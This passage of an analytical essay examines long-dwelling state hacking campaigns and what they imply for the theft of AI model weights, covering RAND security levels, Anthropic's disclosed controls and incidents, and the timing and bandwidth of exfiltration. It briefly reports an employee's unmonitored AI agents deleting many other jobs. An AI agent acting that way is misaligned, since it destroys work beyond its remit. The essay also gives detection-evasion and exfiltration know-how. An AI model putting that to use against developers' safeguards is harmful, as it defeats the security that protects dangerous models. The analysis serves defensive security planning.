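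At another organisation, hackers did return, according to The Hacker News (2026). When the security firm Volexity discovered the intrusion in September 2025, the hackers had been inside for at least 18 months. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo and says that it overlaps with UNC5221. The hackers worked from a file-storage system, using it and stolen passwords to reach the victim's account on Microsoft 365, which provides email and shared documents.

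After the first clean-up, the group got back in with stolen administrator passwords and installed new malware on another storage device. Volexity then found that the hackers had also broken into the company that managed the victim's IT, at around the same time as they infected the storage system. It now believes they first got in through this supplier. The victim's dwell time ended in September 2025, but the victim could not evict the hackers while they still had a way in through the supplier's network.

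In February 2026, Google described attacks in which another suspected Chinese group used a newer version of BRICKSTORM. The group had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a Dell product since mid-2024, more than a year and a half before Google described the attacks.

### F5

F5 is an American company whose main product, BIG-IP, directs and protects network traffic. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. F5 told regulators that on 9 August 2025 it discovered state hackers had long-term access to its systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). The hackers had stolen part of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 had not finished fixing.

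F5 announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after its discovery. It waited at the request of the US Department of Justice, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The Stack noted that the company did not say when the hackers first got in.

Claims Journal (2025) carries a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people briefed by F5 said that the hackers had been in its network since late 2023, which puts their stay at roughly 19 to 22 months. They got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers used BRICKSTORM and moved to the company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Then they did almost nothing for more than a year. F5 declined to comment on the account, and a Chinese official called the accusation against China groundless.

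One of these people said the hackers stayed silent to wait for the company's logs to be deleted, which companies often do after about a year. If this account is right, the hackers were active for less than ten months of a stay that lasted up to 22 months. The wait helped them hide how they had got in, but probably didn't help them reach the source code.

Stolen source code helps hackers find flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. According to Mandiant, the group behind BRICKSTORM takes code from technology companies, looks for such flaws, and uses them to break into the companies' customers. US and British agencies issued warnings after F5's announcement because of this risk. F5 said it had found no sign that the hackers had altered its software, as hackers did in the SolarWinds case, and that it knew of nobody exploiting the undisclosed flaws.

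### Time hidden and time needed

The table compares the cases. The number of days is a range where the accounts give only a month or a season.

| Case | Days hidden | Timing of the theft | What the hackers took or reached | Who detected them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | 356 on average, 1,764 at most | 6.5 terabytes in ten months at one victim | Technical and business files | – |
| NXP | About 790 to 850 | Repeated, with visits every few weeks | Chip designs, emails | Fox-IT, while investigating an airline |
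| SolarWinds | At least 465, probably about 700 | Date of first theft unknown | Source code, control over updates | FireEye, another victim |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 on average | Date of first theft unknown | Source code, emails, passwords | – |
| VerdantBamboo's victim | At least 550 | Date of first theft unknown | Microsoft 365 account | Volexity |
| F5 | About 590 to 680 | Unknown, but the hackers were idle for over a year | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | – |

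The intrusions at NXP and SolarWinds both came to light because the same hackers had also broken in elsewhere. An AI developer shouldn't count on discovering a breach this way. Yoder and colleagues never saw the BRICKSTORM hackers use the same malware sample or control address against two victims, so finding one intrusion gives other victims little to search for. The researchers recommend looking for patterns of behaviour instead, such as a firewall logging in to an employee's computer.

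These cases show that state hackers can steal technical secrets from capable companies, including companies that sell security products, and stay hidden for a year or more. They do not show how often this happens. The campaigns became well known because they were long and at least partly successful, and security firms have little reason to write about intrusions they catch within a day or two. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many similar attempts failed. Some successful thefts are also missing from the record, because the victims never found out or never told the public.

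The table also doesn't show how long hackers took to steal data after breaking in, which is what an AI developer would most like to know. Dwell time gives only an upper limit. If hackers spent 650 days in F5's network and copied the source code before anyone found them, the theft took at most 650 days and possibly far less.

The few precise times in these accounts suggest that individual steps were fast. Yoder and colleagues reproduce an anonymised log of an intruder copying a server that controls an organisation's user accounts. The copying took less than five minutes, and the intruder deleted the copy within half an hour. At one of Chimera's victims, a hacker with access to the company's cloud storage took a document that explained how staff connect to its network, and used it to log in to the company's portal within an hour. The first known theft in that case came before the hacker had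 entered the internal network.

These times leave out the slower work of finding the right machine and getting an account that can access it. The best evidence that this preparation can take a long time is SolarWinds, where the hackers spent at least nine months in the network before their first test. But they were trying to alter a product without its makers noticing, which is harder than copying a file, and they may have taken longer than they needed to.

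Hackers have reasons to stay in a network even when the data is easy to steal. At NXP, employees kept producing new designs and emails, so the hackers could find new material on each visit. At F5, waiting let the logs expire. In both cases the hackers would have stayed a long time even if they could have copied everything they wanted on the first day.

Unlike a stream of designs, a finished model's weights no longer change, so a thief who has copied them once has little reason to come back until the developer produces a better model. The long stays at NXP and F5 therefore probably exaggerate how long a theft of weights would take. But a leading model's weights take up far more space than a typical code repository, which would lengthen the theft, and a thief who wanted to avoid attention might copy them slowly. At the average rate that APT1 achieved against its best-documented victim, copying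 two terabytes would take about three months.

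## Campaigns that kept access for years and took little

The hackers at NXP and F5 stayed for a long time and stole technical secrets. Other state hackers have kept access to American networks for even longer and taken little except passwords. An AI developer that sees no sign of theft therefore can't conclude that its network is free of hackers. A state might not keep access to model weights for years without stealing them, though, because the best-known of these groups was preparing for sabotage.

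### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, which denies any involvement. The main public account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA, the NSA and the FBI published in February 2024 with other US agencies and partners in four allied countries. The agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. At some, they found signs that the group had kept access for at least five years.

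Five years of access means the earliest break-ins happened in early 2019 or before. The agencies first warned the public about the group in May 2023, more than four years later. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of the campaign to mid-2021, so the published start dates differ by more than two years.

The agencies describe a typical pattern. Before breaking in, the group studies the organisation's network, security measures and IT staff. It usually enters through a flaw in an edge device, gets an administrator's password, and uses it to reach a domain controller. This is a server that checks logins and stores the organisation's passwords in scrambled form. The group copies all the scrambled passwords and probably unscrambles them on its own computers. It can then log in as if it were a member of staff.

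Volt Typhoon is the standard example of living off the land. It rarely uses malware once it is inside a network. Removing the group is harder than deleting a program, because it keeps its access mainly through working passwords.

After the group had secured its access, the agencies saw it do little beyond exploring the network. It returned to the same organisations over several years, apparently to check that it could still get in, and stole the passwords again. At one victim it probably copied the password list from three domain controllers within four years. At another it copied the list twice in nine months.

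It did this because a stolen list goes out of date as employees leave and lose their accounts, others change their passwords, and the organisation installs new systems with new accounts. A four-year-old list might contain no working accounts, while a fresh copy covers every current one. An intruder needs only one working administrator account to get in and make the next copy, which is probably why the group could leave long gaps between thefts. Copying the list is also one of the few things such an intruder does that defenders might notice, so keeping access means repeatedly risking detection.

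The agencies concluded that this behaviour was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". They were highly confident that the group wanted to be able to move from office networks to operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power switches) and disrupt it during a crisis or war. In one confirmed case, the group had already reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

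More recent research shows that Volt Typhoon doesn't need to be present in a network for most of the time that it has access. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes how the American telecommunications company tracked the group for three years as it reached targets through chains of hijacked home routers and other devices. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, explains that the group used each chain for a single entry, often stayed for only a few hours or minutes, and then erased its traces. It sometimes returned to the same target later through a new chain. Lumen's Michael Horka told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that sessions lasted about four hours on average.

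An intruder who made one four-hour visit every three months (an invented frequency) would be active in the network for 16 hours a year, or about 0.2% of the time. Their dwell time would still run from the first visit to the day of detection. A defender who looked for suspicious connections at a random moment would almost certainly see none, even though the intruder could return at any time.

### Littleton

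In 2025, Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, published a case study of a break-in at Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. The hackers belonged to a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that they had probably been in the network since February 2023, which gave them more than 300 days of access.

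As at NXP, the warning came from outside. CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* reports that the FBI alerted the utility just before Thanksgiving that year. Thanksgiving was only 295 days after 1 February, so the published figure presumably includes some time between the alert and the hackers' removal. The utility had installed Dragos's monitoring system in August, but the service in which Dragos's analysts search for intruders wasn't fully connected yet.

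The hackers collected data on the utility's control systems but no sensitive customer information. After removing them, the utility changed its network layout so that the data would no longer help them. An AI developer could also redesign its network after a break-in, but that would not protect model weights that had already been stolen.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, took a great deal. It broke into hundreds of companies, including the American telecommunications firms AT&T and Verizon, to gather phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). In some cases it could also access the contents of calls and text messages. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director* says the group has been active since at least 2019, about five years before the public learned of the telecommunications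 break-ins. Its stay in any one company's network may have been much shorter.

This is ordinary espionage, and the group has the same reason to stay as the hackers at NXP did, because there is new material every day. But it has also collected information mainly useful for later break-ins. Between March and December 2024 it "extensively compromised" the network of one state's Army National Guard, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that Defense One (2025) reported on. It took details of that network and of its data traffic with the Guard's networks in every other state and at least four territories. It also took administrators' passwords and network diagrams, which the memo warned could help the group break into those other units.

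T-Mobile fared better than most because it detected the group early. Even so, its staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024. The search ended when the head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system.

### Whether the groups have gone

US officials and private researchers disagree about whether Volt Typhoon kept its access. The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* quotes Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, who said in July 2025 that the group had "really failed" in its plan to stay quietly in American networks until it was needed. She said that after the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners found evidence of the group and asked the agencies for help. An FBI official added that the publicity had forced Chinese hackers to abandon some methods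 and develop new ones.

Seven months later Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said the group was still very active and embedding itself in US infrastructure. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he said there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thinks that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but that many water utilities will never be able to.

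Walter and Lee both have an interest in their claims, since the NSA wants credit for its work and Dragos sells monitoring to utilities. Neither said how many networks had been cleaned or were still infected. Their claims are more compatible than they sound. Walter was judging the group against its aim of staying unnoticed until a crisis, and the agencies did expose it and help some victims find it. Lee was talking about the victims who haven't looked or don't know how to.

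Later evidence supports Lee's view that the group is still operating. Lumen first saw consistent activity on the new chains in November 2023, shortly before US agencies disrupted the network of hijacked routers that the group had been using. The group had therefore begun to build a replacement before it lost the original, and it relied more on the replacement afterwards. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, and Horka warns that this is not a full count. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and agencies in several other countries still named Volt Typhoon among the groups that spy through hijacked devices.

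None of this shows how many of the original victims still have the group in their networks. An organisation that removed the group in 2024 may be clean, may have been broken into again, or may have missed one stolen account. Outsiders would have trouble telling which is true, and the organisation itself might have trouble too.

Less is publicly known about Salt Typhoon's removal. T-Mobile expelled it, but in September 2026, almost two years after the public disclosure, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the risk from the group was "still high". He didn't say which networks, if any, the hackers were still in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body with experts from several agencies and sectors, might have answered some of these questions. But Just Security notes that the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, before they had finished investigating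 the group.

### The cost of holding access

In the earlier cases, states ran long operations that produced stolen designs and source code. Volt Typhoon shows that a state will also maintain access for years even when it has produced almost nothing.

This takes considerable effort. Volt Typhoon takes apart and rebuilds its chains every day, and can assemble a new one in under two minutes. It has used more than 27 classes of device, and reserves particular types for particular positions in the chain. Lumen confirmed four campaigns in which the group exploited flaws that the manufacturers didn't know about, and suspects a fifth. Such flaws are scarce, and each use risks exposing one. Horka told Kapko that much of this effort went "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace". Lee says that a separate group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, breaks into utilities and then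 hands over the access to Volt Typhoon.

Access obtained for one purpose can serve another. The agencies wrote in 2024 that the group stole passwords but not ordinary data. Dragos found that by 2025 the group was copying data from office networks and taking sensor readings and operational data from control systems. Horka has seen it take documents about military operations, and he now thinks it combines espionage with preparation for sabotage. The group may have changed its aims, or investigators may have seen more of what it was doing all along. Either way, a state that held access to an AI developer's network for some other reason, such as reading executives' email, could later use that access to try to steal the weights.

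### How far the comparison with weight theft holds

Hackers planning sabotage have more reason to wait than hackers planning theft. Cutting off a town's water in peacetime would gain China little and would reveal the group's access, so that access is most valuable if saved for a crisis. Stolen model weights are useful immediately, and the developer might never notice the theft.

Weights also lose much of their value within a year or so if Chinese companies are as close behind as Amodei thinks. But a power grid changes slowly, so access to a substation could be as useful in five years as it is today if the passwords still work.

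The agencies describe some of Volt Typhoon's victims as small organisations with limited security, and Littleton is one example. A five-year stay in such a network would be weak evidence of how long the same hackers could last at an AI developer, which has far more money and security staff. However, the group has also targeted telecommunications companies, defence contractors and government agencies, as well as companies that run other organisations' IT, presumably because breaking into one can give access to many customers. A well-defended developer may still have suppliers that are no better protected than Littleton.

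The amount of data is another difference. A password list or a set of network diagrams is small enough to copy in one short visit. Copying two terabytes in a four-hour session would require a steady 1.1 gigabits per second or so, which a chain of hijacked home routers would struggle to sustain. At a tenth of that speed, the copy would take ten sessions. Volt Typhoon's methods work well for keeping access to a network but poorly for removing something as large as a leading model.

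These differences suggest that an intruder who could copy the weights would do so early. But they might wait if they expect the developer to produce a better model soon, or expect a later chance to copy the files unseen. The state hackers at F5 reportedly delayed for concealment, staying idle for more than a year until the logs of their entry had expired.

A simple calculation shows when it would pay to wait for a better model. Suppose an intruder can copy the current model today and expects a better one in 180 days. Let s be the chance that defenders don't find them during those 180 days, and q the chance that copying the current model goes unnoticed. Assume that the thief keeps the copy but loses access if defenders notice. An intruder who copies now gets the current model, worth V₁, and has a chance of q × s of getting the next one too, worth V₂. An intruder who waits gets only the next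 model, with a chance of s. Waiting is better only if

V₂ / V₁ > 1 / (s × (1 − q)).

If the average stay is 393 days, a figure borrowed from BRICKSTORM for illustration, and the chance of detection is the same every day, then s is about 0.63. This gives the following results.

| Chance that the first copying goes unnoticed | How many times as valuable the next model must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 |
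| 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 16 |

A thief who is confident of copying the weights undetected should take them now and come back for the next version. Waiting makes sense mainly for a thief who expects the first attempt to set off an alarm. Saboteurs have the strongest reason to wait, because the victim is bound to notice the attack and an attack in peacetime is worth almost nothing to them. Volt Typhoon's patience therefore fits its goal of sabotage and doesn't imply that a thief of weights would be equally patient.

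A pause in training gives an intruder less reason to wait. If no better model is coming, V₂ is at most equal to V₁, and in this calculation the intruder never gains by waiting. Even under a worldwide halt, when the current weights would keep their value, an intruder who waited would risk being found before copying anything. They would need some other reason to wait, such as the prospect of a later chance to copy the weights with less risk of detection.

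The comparison works best for an intruder who has a foothold in the developer's network but can't yet reach the weights. That intruder has to wait, and someone has to keep funding the access in the meantime. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that a state would fund it, and that its hackers know how to keep a foothold while staff, passwords and equipment change.

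## How well AI developers can keep state hackers out

Outside reviewers and Anthropic itself agree that leading AI developers can't reliably stop a capable state from breaking into their networks and reaching their models' weights. No theft of a leading model's weights has been publicly confirmed.

### RAND's five levels

AI developers' security is usually measured on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. These include stolen passwords, software flaws, equipment tampered with before delivery, bribed employees and physical break-ins at data centres. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes and used expert judgement to estimate how feasible each method was for each class. Each security level on the scale is a set of measures that should probably stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

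| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
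| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The estimates are informed guesses, since nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often states try each route or how often they succeed. The upper levels are so hard to reach because there are many routes, and a developer has to close every one that a given attacker could use. The attacker needs only one, so even excellent protection against stolen passwords doesn't help if a spy can recruit an engineer.

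The scale fits patient intruders less well than hurried ones. Twenty people working for five years put in as many hours as 100 people working for one year, so by effort they belong at SL4. But over five years they get more staff changes, newly discovered flaws and defenders' mistakes to exploit. A developer that could keep the larger team out for a year might still fail to keep the smaller one out for five.

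According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. If that is even partly right, a team of ten criminals can do more in 2026 than RAND expected in 2024, and the measures RAND proposed for SL3 may no longer be enough to stop them.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the report.

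Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thinks this is well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match how they talk about risk. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

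Better security would also slow the companies down. Rosen's proposed improvements include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which get in the way of research. A company that had already stopped training new models would lose less by adopting these measures, though its remaining research and its service to customers would still suffer. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise.

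Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair as far as the exact rating is concerned, because outsiders can't test protections that a company keeps secret or see its undisclosed weaknesses. A proper inspection could move the rating up or down. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same report, also gives the rating as level three or slightly below, which leaves open whether either company fully meets SL3. But the objection does little to help Anthropic on the question of state hackers, because the company had conceded that point four months earlier.

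### What Anthropic says about its own security

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of the company's model weights. The protections follow ASL-3, which is Anthropic's own standard and not RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, explains that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

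In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. If those include the ones Anthropic excludes, Anthropic's own description places it slightly below SL3, which is close to what the reviewers reportedly found.

Anthropic's defences may well stop even "out of scope" state hackers if they rely on guessed passwords or exposed software, as those at NXP and F5 reportedly did. A state might then have to use previously unknown flaws, which are scarce. Volt Typhoon has used such flaws in at least four campaigns, and model weights would be a more obvious reason to use them than most of that group's targets.

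The appendix lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Other controls restrict which programs can run, divide the network into sections and limit outgoing data. Several of these should hinder an intruder who relies on stolen accounts, since a single administrator's password would no longer be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. It has a good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell how well the controls work.

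Anthropic expects keeping state hackers out to get harder. It is adding computing power from more suppliers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences. It also expects its measures against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive.

Those weights may belong to a model that no customer has used. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model, called Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the model it was then offering to selected organisations. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and criticised Anthropic for treating state attackers as out of scope.

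Two incidents in the report give some idea of what Anthropic might fail to notice:

- An employee's AI agents were working without monitoring on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such machines.
- From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the filters against biological misuse for contractors who rate the models' answers. It also switched off the records that would have shown what the filters missed.

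These were failures in monitoring AI use, and Anthropic may have much better records of logins and network traffic, the kind that would reveal a hacker. But the second fault lasted about 11 months even though nobody was trying to hide it. The agents in the first incident were caught because they did damage, which a careful thief would avoid.

### Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers

Far less is public about other developers. The reviews reported in December covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders from those two companies, Google DeepMind and others. The Washington Times (2024) summed up the security measures at some leading developers as "pitiful". That judgement is too old to describe any company today. A more recent essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates the leading companies as a group at broadly SL3.

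Google has some advantages. It designs many of its own chips, runs its own data centres and has long experience with state hackers. In January 2010 it announced that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China, and it rebuilt much of its internal security afterwards. Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses RAND's security levels as targets for protecting models with dangerous abilities. None of this shows which level Google has reached. Anthropic has said that no leading developer can stop the best state hackers. That presumably includes Google, but Anthropic can't see inside Google's network.

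No comparable review of a Chinese developer is public. Many of the best Chinese models need no protection from theft because their developers publish the weights. Unreleased models do need protection, and the little evidence about security is not encouraging. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

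The worry about a long pause also applies to Chinese developers. Under a worldwide halt, they too would hold weights that other states wanted, and American intelligence agencies are among the most capable attackers in the world.

### Known intrusions and thefts

The best-known break-in at an AI developer happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The hacker read a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

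An insider committed the most serious proven theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, but did not include model weights. Google found the copying only after it noticed Ding uploading more files in December 2023, while he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

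Ding already had access to the files, so his case is evidence about how well Google detects theft, not about how easily a hacker could break in. To a monitoring system, an intruder with a stolen employee account can look much like a dishonest employee, and Google took about 19 months from the first upload to notice Ding. But a leading model takes up far more space than a thousand documents, so a theft of weights would be much less likely to go unnoticed for that long.

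In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got unauthorised access to some of its models, though not to the weights. They used a flaw to obtain a key for querying models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, as victims did in about a third of Mandiant's cases, and cut it off within 90 minutes.

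That September, three people from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so they had no reason to hide or to stay. Breaking in also falls far short of copying a model. But the team was much smaller than RAND's ten-person example for SL3, and a state could assign hundreds of people. The break-in therefore makes it easier to believe the second premise of the argument about a pause, that an intruder may already be inside a developer's network.

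Model weights have leaked from developers, but not through any known state break-in. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Both leaks came to light because the people responsible posted the files online, whereas a state that stole weights would keep them to itself.

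The US accusations of 2026 mostly concern distillation. Anthropic has joined the US security agencies in making them, and its September report names Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). News stories often call distillation "copying" or "stealing" a model, so it is easily confused with the theft of weights. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in another model.

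### What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has become public since. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a theft and disclosed it by now.

Let p be the probability, before considering the public record, that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Let d be the chance that the public would know about such a theft by now. Given that no theft is known, the probability falls to

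p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table shows the result for two starting points. The inputs are invented, since nobody has measured d.

| Chance the public would know by now | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 25% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

The chance that a theft would be public by now, d, is probably low. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and victims such as NXP and F5 have been slow to notice thefts and to disclose them. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might never disclose it, to protect its source. If half of all thefts were noticed and half of those were public by now, d would be 25%. Someone who initially thought a theft was 50% likely should then still think it about 43% likely if none had been made public.

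A theft is also more likely to have been disclosed the longer ago it happened. A theft in 2023 has had three years to become public, while one in October 2026 has had two months. The public record therefore gives the most information about thefts of old models, which are worth little to a thief today, and very little about thefts of the models a developer would hold at the start of a pause.

But d isn't zero. A theft of terabytes can leave traces in network records, and if anyone noticed, many people at the developer and in government would hear about it. Anthropic has published several embarrassing incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. US officials have also publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, so they might do the same over stolen weights if they had evidence they could share.

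Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly evaded Anthropic's controls to collect Claude transcripts for distillation, which suggests that they didn't have the weights of the models they were copying. A company with the weights could run Claude on its own computers and generate as many transcripts as it liked. The distillation is weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence agencies lacked the weights, because they might steal a model for their own hacking operations and not share it with any company.

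The lack of a known case is better evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. If each theft had an independent 25% chance of being public by now, the chance that none was public would be 75% for one theft, 32% for four and 10% for eight. The chances might not be independent, since one group could have carried out all the thefts using the same undetected method. Even so, it would be surprising if states had regularly stolen leading models for years without a single case becoming public.

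This reasoning doesn't apply to an intruder who is inside a developer's network but hasn't reached the weights, because there is no model theft for anyone to discover or announce.

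## How a foothold becomes a theft of model weights, and how long it takes

After taking over one employee's account at an AI developer, an intruder usually still has to learn which people and systems can access the model weights, obtain that access, reach the machines that store the weights, and copy them out. There is no public case to go by, so any estimate of the time to theft has to be built up from all four steps.

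### From the office network to the weights

An intruder with a foothold in the office network can see many accounts and machines, but few of them help reach the weights. To find the useful ones, the intruder reads emails and internal documents, as the BRICKSTORM hackers read the mail of developers and administrators. This may take days or months, depending on how cautious the intruder is and how openly employees write about the systems. RAND (2024) recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping every copy on a small number of closely monitored systems, which leaves fewer useful accounts to find. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also mentions decoys, which are fake files or systems that no employee has a reason to open. Opening one could expose the intruder, so a careful intruder has to explore more slowly.

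An intruder can get access in minutes at a company where one administrator's password opens everything. Under Anthropic's two-person rule, an intruder with one stolen account cannot get access until they control a second account or find a flaw in the system. Each request also needs a reason, and the permission expires automatically.

Permissions that expire quickly also hinder slow copying. Anthropic's most powerful cloud accounts require an identity check every hour, which would add up to 2,400 checks in 100 days. Another control, which Anthropic described in February 2026, prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, where an intruder could take as long as needed to copy them.

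An intruder with the right account may still be blocked, because only devices that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The intruder may need a separate software flaw to get past each barrier, and may have to wait for one to appear. RAND suggests going further by putting the weights behind an interface that lets questions in and answers out but doesn't allow copying. This is possible because most people and programs that use a model never need to read its weights in full.

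These barriers only help if the weights stay behind them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5 protection, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this would probably become less common. An intruder who found such a laptop could skip most of the steps between a foothold and the theft.

Mandiant's red teams take five to seven days on average to reach their objective. That is probably close to the minimum for a developer with controls like Anthropic's, because a red team loses little if caught and so can move faster than a spy. The SolarWinds hackers, who had a harder task, spent nine months or more preparing for it. A reasonable range for the time it takes to reach the weights is therefore one week to nine months, though neither figure was measured at an AI developer.

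### Copying a terabyte

One trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger example, based roughly on GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes.

| Copying speed | 1 terabyte | 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
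| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.3 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 360 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | 9.9 years |

Data centre connections are far faster than 100 megabits a second, so without limits the copying would probably take less than a day. Ten gigabytes a day is about half the average rate at which APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one company.

Copying the weights more slowly makes the traffic less conspicuous but gives defenders more time to find the intruder and react. Being caught halfway is also worse for a thief of weights than for most spies. Half of a company's chip designs would still be useful, but Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

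### Limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, many of them already used by other security-conscious companies. A more unusual control limited how much data could leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic explained that, with such limits, an unusual amount of traffic can reveal that someone is copying the weights while there is still time to block it. The company called the limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

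Such a limit can greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success. Suppose intruders stay hidden for 393 days on average, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, and the chance of detection is the same every day. An intruder who needs one day to copy a terabyte then has a better than 99% chance of finishing before being detected. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day lowers that chance to 78%, and a limit of one gigabyte a day lowers it to 8%. The few intruders who succeed at the slowest rate get a model that is almost three years old. The real chances would be lower, because the copying itself can give the intruder away.

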